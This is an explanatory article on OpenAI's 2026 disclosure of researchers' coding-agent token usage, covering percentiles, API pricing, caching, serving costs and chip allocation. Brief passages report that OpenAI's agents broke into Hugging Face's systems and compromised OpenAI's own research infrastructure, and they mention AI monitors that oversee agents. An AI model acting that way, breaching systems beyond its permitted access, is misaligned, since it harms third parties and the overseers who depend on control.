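# OpenAI researchers' use of over $7,000 a day in AI agent tokens: what the figure means, what it costs and what it buys

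## What did OpenAI disclose in September 2026?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code for a person. The researchers, who design, train and test OpenAI's models, had come to rely on these agents during 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Headline writers often turned the larger figure into the claim that OpenAI researchers "spend $7,000 a day".

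The figure of over $7,000 a day in AI agent tokens is for a heavy user at OpenAI, and most of that user's colleagues use far less. It is based on list prices, so it doesn't show what OpenAI paid. OpenAI also counts support staff as researchers.

### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training creates the model, and running it afterward to produce output is called inference. Every token takes computing, so companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

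Outside developers use OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. The API price is the public rate they pay, in dollars per million tokens, and it varies by model. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a market index on which a million tokens cost over $2 in June 2026 and 99 cents on 5 September.

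Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, a coding agent keeps working through a task. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a commentary on a Korean site for machine-learning programmers, explains that a person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs tests and reports the result. It can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job. Such tools began as something close to autocomplete, but people now give them whole tasks. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex, which the company launched in May 2025.

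### The post and the reasons for it

The figures come from *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a blog post credited to OpenAI, with no individual author named. OpenAI published it on the Sunday of Labor Day weekend, along with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the growing risks of AI.

OpenAI says it published because artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, must be under democratic control, which requires an informed public debate. In its view, that debate needs reports on particular risks, incidents and safeguards, but also information about how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies that build them, where outsiders can't see it. OpenAI also hopes to encourage other companies to make similar disclosures and to help the field agree on shared ways to measure AI's role in research.

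OpenAI says it is tracking its progress toward "RSI", which stands for recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI does AI research, the research yields a better AI, and the better AI does the next round. In *Research acceleration*, a note on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI never expands the acronym. PyTorchKR traced OpenAI's own definition to a blueprint for federal regulation that the company issued on 3 June 2026. There, OpenAI describes RSI as AI speeding up the development of AI and says it already sees early signs of this.

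OpenAI's blueprint proposes that the law require AI companies to publish transparency reports covering progress toward RSI, with deletions allowed to protect security and trade secrets. The September post is a voluntary example of such a report. OpenAI keeps the same exception for itself, promising to stay open while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". That leaves room for gaps, and the post has several large ones.

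OpenAI also writes in the post that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue, and that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. The post describes the training OpenAI paused after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. It also covers how much code researchers write, how many experiments they run and how often agents succeed at their tasks.

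### The automated research intern

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Pachocki had set that goal in a livestream in October 2025, along with the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said OpenAI would build the automated researcher and spell out what it meant by one, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". Pachocki warned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

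In its September post, OpenAI defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had described it more loosely before the deadline. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he speaks of a system to which one can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The later definition adds that the tasks are well-defined and that a human directs the work, and it requires only some of the tasks to be that long.

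OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it does not name a test that the system had to pass or a score that would have counted as failure. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was judging its own work, using its own goal, definition and measurements. The announcement could still be true, and a system that can do some multi-day tasks under supervision is plausible for late 2026. The usage figures don't show whether OpenAI reached the goal, because a researcher can use many tokens on an agent that fails.

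The March 2028 goal is even vaguer. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning (the technique behind today's models) and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The Decoder had reported a much broader goal of building a system of many agents that independently tackles hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. OpenAI claims "strong progress" toward the 2028 goal but gives no figure. It writes that, for now, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

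### What the $600 and the $7,000 mean

OpenAI says the median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. PyTorchKR reads the company's chart as showing $0 a day in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August. Both published figures are now out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) put October usage at about $2,400 a day for the median and $23,000 for the top tenth.

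The median and the 90th percentile are positions in a queue. Line everyone up from the lightest user to the heaviest. The median user has half of the people below them, and the 90th-percentile user has nine tenths below them. Here is an invented group of ten, with the value of the tokens each person used in a day:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
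| Usage | $0 | $20 | $80 | $200 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $1,800 | $3,500 | $7,000 |

F has five of the ten below, so F is the median user. J has nine of the ten below and is the 90th-percentile user. (With so few people a statistician would often take the midpoint between E and F as the median. In an organization of hundreds the difference hardly matters.)

Only J in this group uses $7,000 of tokens a day, so it would be wrong to say that "they use $7,000 a day." The ten people together use $14,600 a day, and J accounts for nearly half of that. If everyone used as much as J, the total would be $70,000. The mean is $1,460 per person, which is more than twice what F uses and about a fifth of what J uses.

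OpenAI does not give the mean for its researchers, but its two figures imply a minimum if they cover the same people. In that case, a tenth of them use at least $7,000 a day, and another four tenths use at least $600. Even if everyone in the lower half used nothing, the mean would be at least 0.1 × $7,000 plus 0.4 × $600, or $940. The figures don't imply an upper limit, because they would be the same whether the people above the 90th percentile used $8,000 each or $80,000 each.

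Some press reports applied these figures to too many researchers. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*, relaying Business Insider, told Ukrainian readers that "active users" of the tool spend over $7,000 every day, although a researcher with $600 of daily usage is surely active too. ITPro's headline correctly said "some researchers", but its article stated that researchers "now spend around $600 each day", which presents the median as if it applied to every researcher.

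OpenAI calculated the dollar figures by working out what an outside customer would have paid for the tokens its researchers used. "Spend" is therefore misleading, because OpenAI runs its own models and does not pay itself the retail price. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the percentiles correctly but described the median researcher as "burning" $600 a day "in computing costs" and the heavy users as "spending" their $7,000. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) headlined its story *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), roughly "Burning $7,000 a day! OpenAI researchers are using AI like crazy to write code". The text of that story correctly explains that the numbers are a theoretical cost at market prices and that OpenAI did not necessarily pay as much.

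OpenAI describes the $600 as "at API prices" but the $7,000 only as "of tokens." The Rundown AI, a newsletter, takes both to be at API prices, as does nearly everyone else. That is the sensible reading, because OpenAI mentions no other price.

### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI's other headline figure does not depend on token prices. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organization as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. At that ratio, if ten people each worked eight hours, for a total of 80 hours, their agents would run for a total of 248 hours. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

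One agent that runs day and night logs three agent-workdays in 24 hours, two of them outside its owner's working hours. If every researcher kept one agent running around the clock, the organization's ratio would be close to 3.1. OpenAI publishes only the total, so the ratio doesn't show how much agent time a typical researcher uses.

The ratio also doesn't measure results. Eight hours of running time count as one agent-workday whether the agent delivers a working experiment or a mess that someone has to throw away. Kahn opened the Fortune article by stating that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day its human researchers work, but the company had reported running time, not output. Two days after the post, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a company statement by OpenAI's Sarah Friar, repeated the ratio and again specified that it covered the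 research organization in mid-August and was based on an eight-hour day.

### Whom OpenAI counted, and what it left out

OpenAI's appendix on methods is short. It contains some general remarks on how hard this kind of measurement is, followed by two definite points.

One concerns the word "researcher", which OpenAI applies to any member of its research organization. That includes some people who build the infrastructure for experiments, manage research projects or "otherwise support the enterprise". Including them may not lower the median, because infrastructure work is largely coding, and agents are good at that. Even in business functions, over a quarter of what staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Without separate figures for each kind of job, nobody outside the company can tell whether the broad definition raises or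 lowers the median.

The metrics cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools researchers rely on change so fast. OpenAI does not specify which tools it missed or how much researchers used them. Missing usage can only lower a person's measured total, so the true median and 90th percentile are at or above the published figures.

OpenAI calls its measurement efforts "still preliminary". It concedes that the indicators that are easiest to collect, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret because their relation to research progress is uncertain. The same doubt applies to the value of tokens used.

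OpenAI doesn't disclose the total number of tokens, the mean usage per researcher or the headcount of its research organization. Without the headcount, readers can't work out a total from the usage per person. The floor of $940 would imply at least $940,000 of tokens a day at list price for every thousand people, but the organization could have well under or well over a thousand.

It also does not identify the models the agents ran on. The API price depends on the model, so $7,000 could represent a moderate number of tokens from an expensive model or a much larger number from a cheap one.

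## How can one researcher use $7,000 of tokens in a day?

On OpenAI's price list of late August 2026, $7,000 buys 350 million tokens of text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of its three flagship models at that time. At standard speed, the same money could instead buy 17.5 billion of the model's cheapest tokens, which are for text it has read recently and is reading again. Nobody types or skims that much in a day. Most of the tokens behind a figure like $7,000 probably come from agents rereading their own work, and a heavy user has many agents doing this at once.

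### Why agents read far more than they write

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a coding agent has to send it everything relevant each time. The text in a request is called the context.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why an experiment crashed. The first request contains the agent's standing instructions, a description of its tools and the researcher's question. The model replies with a command, perhaps to open a log file. The agent's software runs the command, adds the command and the file's contents to the original request, and sends it all back to the model. The model then writes another command, to open a different file or try a fix, and this repeats until it reports that it has finished. By the fiftieth request, the model is reading 49 rounds of commands and results to write the next command.

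In a hypothetical session, the first request is 20,000 tokens long and each round adds 2,000 more, made up of 500 the model writes and 1,500 from files and results. After 50 requests, the model has written 25,000 tokens and read 3.45 million, or 138 times as many. Only 118,000 of the tokens it read were new.

Token use grows faster than the number of steps in a job, because the agent reads a longer context at each step. If the same agent makes 100 requests, it reads 11.9 million tokens, about three and a half times as many as it reads in 50 requests. Coding agents limit this growth by replacing older parts of a long context with a summary, but the model still reads much more than it writes.

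### What each kind of token costs

OpenAI charges more for output than for input, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a long stretch of input all at once. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI's servers can reuse the calculations they already did for that text. This is called caching, and it cuts the price of the repeated tokens by 90%. Putting text into the cache costs 25% more than the ordinary input price.

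These were the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in late August, in dollars per million tokens:

| Mode | New input | Cache write | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Standard, long context | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.80 | $30.00 |
| Fast | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.80 | $40.00 |
| Batch or flex | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $10.00 |

The cost of a job is the number of tokens of each kind, in millions, times the price of that kind:

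cost = (new input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

With caching, the hypothetical 50-request job costs $2.42, compared with $14.30 without it. Writing 118,000 tokens to the cache costs $0.59, rereading 3.33 million cached tokens costs $1.33, and generating 25,000 output tokens costs $0.50. Rereading makes up more than half of the bill, even with a 90% discount.

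The discount ends when the cache lapses. Morph, a vendor of AI tools for developers, reports in *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* that by late October the ordinary cache-write price covered 30 minutes of storage, and 12 hours cost twice as much. The time limit matters for research because an agent may wait hours for an experiment's result. At August's standard rates, rereading 200,000 tokens of context from the cache costs 8 cents, while writing them back after the cache has lapsed costs $1.

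A researcher would need to run about 2,900 jobs at $2.42 each to spend $7,000 in a day. But real jobs can be much longer than the $2.42 job, and several things raise the rates.

One way is to use fast mode, which OpenAI called priority processing until 30 July. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, it runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, and every rate in the August price list is doubled. The extra cost is easy to justify when a researcher is waiting for an answer. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it valued its researchers' tokens at standard or fast-mode rates, and this alone makes the number of tokens behind the $7,000 uncertain by a factor of two.

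Very long contexts also cost extra. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, a surcharge applies to the full session once a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-5.5*. The invented agent would exceed that threshold at its 128th request if it never summarized anything.

The choice of model matters most. GPT-6 Astra, which heads a later OpenAI price list, costs exactly 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for every kind of token. The 50-request job would cost about $12 on GPT-6 Astra in fast mode, but only 13 cents at standard speed on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the August flagships. That is nearly a hundredfold difference for the same number of tokens. (A weaker model might also need more steps, or fail.)

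### Peter Steinberger's $1.3 million month

The best public example of a very large agent bill comes from Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and joined OpenAI in February 2026. In May Steinberger posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 in API charges for 30 days of work on OpenClaw. The charges covered 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, mainly to GPT-5.5. OpenAI covered the bill, so this figure too is the list price of usage that no outside customer paid for.

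The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Steinberger's three-person team ran about 100 Codex agents at a time. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, searched for security holes, merged duplicate bug reports, wrote fixes and proposed new changes based on the project's plans. Other agents watched for drops in performance and reported them to the team's chat server. A new bug report or code change can start an agent, so much of this work begins without anyone typing a request.

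The requests averaged about 79,000 tokens each. The invented agent above reaches that size at around its thirtieth step, so that is an ordinary length for a request in the middle of a job. The average price was $2.16 per million tokens. GPT-5.5's standard prices per million are $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output, so a large majority of the tokens must have been cached input, which is text the agents were rereading.

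If all 100 agents ran without a break, each one made a request every 34 seconds and used 201 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $435. At those rates, $7,000 a day pays for 3.2 billion tokens, or 16 agents running nonstop. The median researcher's $600 a day pays for 1.4 agents.

But Steinberger's agents were using fast mode, and he said that switching it off would cut the bill to about $300,000 a month. On that estimate, each agent would cost $100 a day, so $7,000 would pay for 70 of them.

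The $300,000 figure looks too low for the listed prices. If all 603 billion tokens were cached input, the cheapest kind, they would cost $301,500 on GPT-5.5 at standard speed, before counting any new input or anything the agents wrote. If fast mode doubled the price in May, as it did on the August list, switching it off would halve the bill to about $650,000. Some of the requests may have gone to cheaper models, as GPT-5.5 was only the main one. Steinberger may also have been giving a rough guess.

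Outside data gives some support for the higher figure. *Pricing Hike Drives Input-Dependent Cost Increases* summarizes April 2026 logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. It gives an average GPT-5.5 price of $1.10 per million tokens for inputs of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens. Steinberger's average request falls in that range, and doubling $1.10 for fast mode gives $2.20, close to the actual $2.16. This is a secondhand summary of other people's usage, so the match could be luck.

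| | Bill as posted | Half the bill | Steinberger's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 30 days | $1,305,089 | $652,544 | $300,000 |
| Average per million tokens | $2.16 | $1.08 | $0.50 |
| Cost per agent per day | $435 | $218 | $100 |
| Tokens for $7,000 | 3.2 billion | 6.5 billion | 14.1 billion |
| Agents for $7,000 a day | 16 | 32 | 70 |

The bill as posted comes to $14,500 a day for each of the three people on the team. That is about twice what the 90th-percentile researcher used in August, and Steinberger's team reached it three months earlier. So one person can use well over $7,000 of tokens a day, given enough ongoing work for agents. Steinberger's team had enough because its popular open-source project gets a constant stream of bug reports and proposed changes. A researcher has to find that much work in experiments and their supporting code.

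### How many agents people at OpenAI run

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how people use Codex, with data up to 11 June 2026. Most of the authors work at OpenAI, and two professors took part as its paid contractors. The paper compares individuals with personal accounts, people whose employers have business accounts, and OpenAI's workers.

To protect privacy, the researchers used language models instead of reading users' messages themselves. The models sorted requests by type of task and estimated how long an experienced person would take to do each one. The time estimates cover only a 0.1% sample of individual users, so they don't apply to OpenAI's staff. The figures on how many agents people run, and for how long, come from the timing of requests, not from a model's judgment.

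For each person, Johnston and colleagues found the largest number of agents working at the same time during the week before 11 June. They counted agents in separate conversations whose work overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

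Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of workers ran five or more at once at some point in the week. That figure counts each worker's peak for the week, so someone who ran five agents for a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week.

Running time is more informative. Johnston and colleagues added up how long each person's agents were active in a day, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes because an agent that is inactive for that long is usually waiting for its user. On 11 June, the median OpenAI worker's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about nine agents running throughout an eight-hour workday or three running day and night.

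OpenAI's staff use more AI than people elsewhere partly because they have no limit on how much they can use. They also share more of their setup. Codex lets people save the instructions for a frequent job as a "skill", which they can reuse or share with colleagues. Someone with saved instructions can start a fifth agent in a few seconds. In the week to 11 June, 96.2% of OpenAI's Codex users used at least one skill, compared with 30.4% in other organizations.

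These figures are for the whole company, including lawyers and recruiters. For researchers alone, OpenAI's September post showed that a growing number ran four or more agents at once at their daily peak. The count included subagents, so a researcher whose one agent started three more would qualify. By October more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's article on OpenAI's November post. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, which is equivalent to just under two agents running around the clock.

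### Is the running time enough to explain $7,000?

By mid-August a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using over $7,000 of tokens a day, which seems too much for one person. If Steinberger's 100 agents ran continuously, they cost about $18 an hour each, even in fast mode. At that rate, the 71 hours of agent time a day used by the 99th-percentile worker in June would cost only about $1,300.

Some of the difference comes from growth in usage between the two dates. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' usage was growing at that rate. The June paper also leaves out agents that run from automated scripts and counts only work that users start themselves, which may exclude subagents. Researchers may well use more of both kinds of agent than the average employee.

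The researchers' agents also seem to cost more per hour than Steinberger's did. In August, they worked 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours if an average researcher works about eight hours a day. If the mean of at least $940 a day covers the same usage, the list price is at least $38 an hour, more than twice Steinberger's rate. Longer contexts, more frequent requests or a more expensive model could explain the difference.

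At $38 an hour, $7,000 buys 184 hours of agent time, enough to run about eight agents around the clock or 23 agents for eight hours. The true number of agents may be lower, because $38 is a minimum, or higher, if the heaviest users' agents cost less to run than average.

The same calculation for October gives at least $71 an hour. If the top tenth's agents cost at least the average, $23,000 a day would cover at most about 320 hours of agent time, or 13 agents running around the clock. By then, GPT-6 Astra was on sale at 2.5 times the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If researchers had moved their agents to it, their daily figures would have risen even if they used the same number of tokens.

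## What does this usage cost OpenAI itself?

In August, $7,000 of tokens probably cost OpenAI between $2,100 and $4,300 to produce. OpenAI doesn't publish its costs, so that range is based on leaked profit margins, and the true cost could lie outside it. OpenAI may also give up more than it spends, because a chip that runs a researcher's agent can't serve a customer or run an experiment at the same time.

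### Three prices for the same token

Besides its API price, a token has a serving cost, which is what OpenAI spends on chips, power and upkeep to produce it. It also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the chips could have done instead.

Suppose OpenAI rents a server for $100 an hour, and a researcher's agents keep it fully busy for an hour, producing tokens worth $250 at API prices. The serving cost is $100. If customers were waiting for the server, OpenAI gives up $250 of sales. If the server would otherwise have been idle, OpenAI gives up almost nothing, because it owes the rent either way.

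The opportunity cost can therefore change from hour to hour while the price list stays the same. Agents that work at quiet times may cost OpenAI little beyond electricity. But if the server would otherwise have run an important experiment, the opportunity cost could be well over $250.

The serving cost per token also depends on how busy the server is, because the rent is the same however few requests it handles. At half load, the hypothetical server produces $125 worth of tokens for the same $100 in rent, so the serving cost rises from 40% of the list price to 80%.

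OpenAI has committed to paying for much of its computing power years ahead. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts those commitments at $15 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2027 and $80 billion for 2028. If researchers used fewer tokens, OpenAI would still owe these amounts, but it would have more chips free for other work. It would save money only if it could sign smaller contracts later.

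### Estimating the serving cost

The serving cost is the share of sales left after subtracting the profit margin. If OpenAI keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to run its models, the serving cost is the other 30 cents. The leaked margins cover OpenAI's products as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of API tokens.

The highest margin is the compute margin, which Fortune (2025) describes as an internal figure for the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (Muppidi) puts it at about 70% in October 2025, up from about 52% at the end of 2024. At a 70% margin, the $7,000 of tokens cost OpenAI $2,100 to serve.

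OpenAI's gross margin is much lower. The Decoder reported that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, as OpenAI bought expensive computing power at short notice to meet demand. The latest figure is 39% for the first quarter of 2026, from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which relays a report on documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. At that margin, $7,000 of tokens cost OpenAI $4,270.

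The cost of serving free ChatGPT users accounts for much of the gap between the two margins. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million free users, and that the 33% gross margin includes this cost. The calculation should exclude it because it is unrelated to the cost of a researcher's tokens. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's total inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, which makes the free users' share about 35%.

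If that share was the same in early 2026, and inference made up all of the costs behind the gross margin, then inference cost 61% of revenue, and the part for paying users was about 40% of revenue. At that rate, $7,000 of tokens would have cost OpenAI about $2,800 to provide.

| Basis for the estimate | Serving cost as share of list price | Median user, $600 | 90th-percentile user, $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
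| Compute margin, October 2025 | 30% | $180 | $2,100 |
| Gross margin, early 2026, without free users | 40% | $240 | $2,800 |
| Gross margin, early 2026, as reported | 61% | $366 | $4,270 |

The middle row is the best guess for 2026, although it combines numbers from three sources that may define their terms differently. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives an outside estimate closer to the bottom row, with $4 billion of inference costs, $6 billion of revenue and a gross margin of around 30%.

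The bottom row looks too high given OpenAI's prices. In August OpenAI sold the same tokens at half price to customers who accepted slower service. If it made no loss on those sales, tokens priced at $7,000 at standard rates cost it at most $3,500 to serve. But half-price work can run on chips that would otherwise be idle, so OpenAI might gain from selling it below its average cost.

Subscriptions add more uncertainty, because the reported margins combine them with API sales. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that his past 30 days of Codex use would have cost $980 at API prices, while he was paying OpenAI $100 a month. If serving costs were 40% of list price, OpenAI spent $392 to serve him and lost $292.

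If many subscribers resemble Willison, OpenAI's average token sells for far less than the list price. A cost of 40% of revenue would then be less than 40% of list price, and the $7,000 of tokens would have cost OpenAI less than $2,800. Subscribers who hardly use the product push the estimate up. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which group affects it more.

The margin figures also predate the usage. In June 2026, OpenAI engineers told colleagues that they had cut inference costs by more than half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. The cuts applied to serving visitors without an account, who can use only a few features, and it is unclear whether the savings carry over to the full product. If they also applied to coding agents, the $2,800 would drop below $1,400.

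### Why researchers have little reason to economize

A researcher at OpenAI pays none of the three prices, so they have a reason to use agents for anything that might help. An agent with a one-in-fifty chance of finding a bug is worth starting from the researcher's point of view, even if it uses $200 of tokens.

Researchers have no cap on their usage, so they also have little reason to choose a cheaper model or turn off fast mode, even if either would save a lot of money.

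Using agents takes researchers' time, since someone has to describe the task and read the result. This limits how many agents a person can sensibly run, though less so when agents start subagents or work through the night.

Subscribers to flat-rate plans are in a similar position. Willison got $2,180 worth of tokens from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic for $200, and he might have used far fewer at the list price. For the same reason, a researcher who uses $7,000 of tokens in a day doesn't necessarily think they are worth $7,000.

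Large companies have to be more careful. Willison had assumed they got discounts like his, then learned they were paying API prices. Uber spent its yearly AI budget in four months and then capped usage, according to ITPro.

Leaving usage free can still make sense for OpenAI. Suppose some agents use $7,000 of tokens at list price, cost $2,800 to serve and do work worth $5,000 to the company. A team that had to pay list price out of its budget would turn that work down, and OpenAI would lose a net gain of $2,200. The argument reverses when chips are scarce, because a customer might have paid the $7,000, or another team might have had a better use for the chips.

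### The least it can add up to

The August percentiles imply a mean of at least $940 a day per person, or $0.94 million a day for every 1,000 people. The October figures raise that minimum to $3,260 a day per person (0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400). This minimum holds whether $23,000 is the least that anyone in the top tenth used or the average for that group.

The floor assumes that OpenAI ranked the same people, over the same period and at the same prices, for both percentiles. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the people were the same. The $600 is for the median "researcher ranked by agent usage", while the $7,000 is for a "user in our research organization". If a fifth of the staff never used agents and OpenAI left them out of only the $7,000 ranking, 8% of the staff would reach $7,000 instead of 10%, and the floor would be $812.

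Here are the minimum figures for every 1,000 people if serving costs are 30% to 61% of list price. The yearly figures are the daily figures multiplied by 365, so they are too high if OpenAI's daily figures cover only workdays.

| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| List price per day | $0.94 million | $3.26 million |
| Serving cost per day | $0.28–0.57 million | $0.98–1.99 million |
| List price per year | $343 million | $1.19 billion |
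| Serving cost per year | $103–209 million | $357–726 million |

OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is how much a company's spending exceeds the money coming in. A full year of usage at October's floor would equal 0.8% to 1.6% of the 2026 burn for every 1,000 people. The floor for the actual year is much lower because researchers used few tokens in January.

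OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast implies more than $41 billion over the rest of the year. Although researchers' agent use took off in the same months, the floor is too low to show that their tokens are a large part of the burn. Even at the highest serving-cost estimate, 1,000 researchers would have to average about $20,000 each a day at list price all year to account for a tenth of the $45 billion. With 3,000 researchers, the average would have to be about $6,700.

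Lost sales also look small. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, or about $109 million a day. If every token at the August floor had displaced a sale at list price, OpenAI would have lost 0.9% of its daily revenue for every 1,000 researchers. The true mean could be several times the floor.

### Agents and experiments on the same chips

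The chips that run agents can also train and test new models, so running agents leaves fewer for experiments. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or the final training of models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), which relied on media reports. Codex did not exist then, and OpenAI's September post gives no such breakdown for 2026.

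Agents also increase demand for chips to run experiments, because a researcher whose agents write the code for five experiments instead of one needs chips to run all five. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for research and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. So the better agents get at preparing experiments, the more OpenAI gives up when it uses a chip to run an agent instead of an experiment.

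OpenAI published some data on how its chips move between uses when it restricts one use. The data concern reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for good results. OpenAI imposed two rounds of restrictions, which readers of press coverage could easily confuse.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, which runs programs in isolated spaces. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows around the new limits. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, some chips remained assigned to Astra-class models, which include GPT-6 Astra, but most of that computing went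 to testing the new safety and security measures.

The second round came on 7 August, when OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models. It then restricted Astra to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the number of chips on Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while the number on other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall.

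These percentages are enough to work out how large each group was. Other models must have had nearly three times as many chips as Astra-class models before 7 August, because a 17.2% rise could not otherwise offset so much of a 59.2% fall. For every 100 chips in the RL work that OpenAI analyzed, the change was roughly this:

| | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
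| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and mentions anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use for restricted work. That is plausible, and if it is right, chips at OpenAI usually have another worthwhile use. A researcher's agents would then have an opportunity cost most of the time, even though the researcher never sees it.

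The evidence is one week of data, though. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown that week, so work on other models might have grown anyway. Some of the Astra-class work may have ended because the security tests were finished. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the substitute work was as valuable as the work it replaced.

The July shutdown shows that computing power doesn't always move so easily. When one model was restricted, researchers could still train others with the same tools, but losing a shared service disrupted many projects at once. All of these data are also about moving chips between kinds of RL training, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI could move chips between training and the servers that run coding agents, which may need different software and security.

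### Costs outside the $7,000

OpenAI also pays for the time people spend checking the agents' work. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If a researcher's time costs $300 an hour (an invented rate), two hours of checking adds $600 a day. That is as much as the median user's tokens at list price, and probably more than twice what those tokens cost to serve.

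OpenAI also uses AI to monitor its agents. In August it estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely by type of work, Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. If that rate applies to researchers' coding agents, monitoring adds between $420 and $850 to the cost of serving $7,000 of tokens. Mink notes that the checks can also slow or stop legitimate work.

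Experiment compute could be a much larger omission. The $7,000 includes the tokens an agent uses to start a training run, but not the chips that do the training. Suppose the 50-request job from earlier, which cost $2.42 in tokens, ends with an experiment that runs on eight chips for 12 hours. At a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, the experiment costs $288, about 120 times as much as the tokens.

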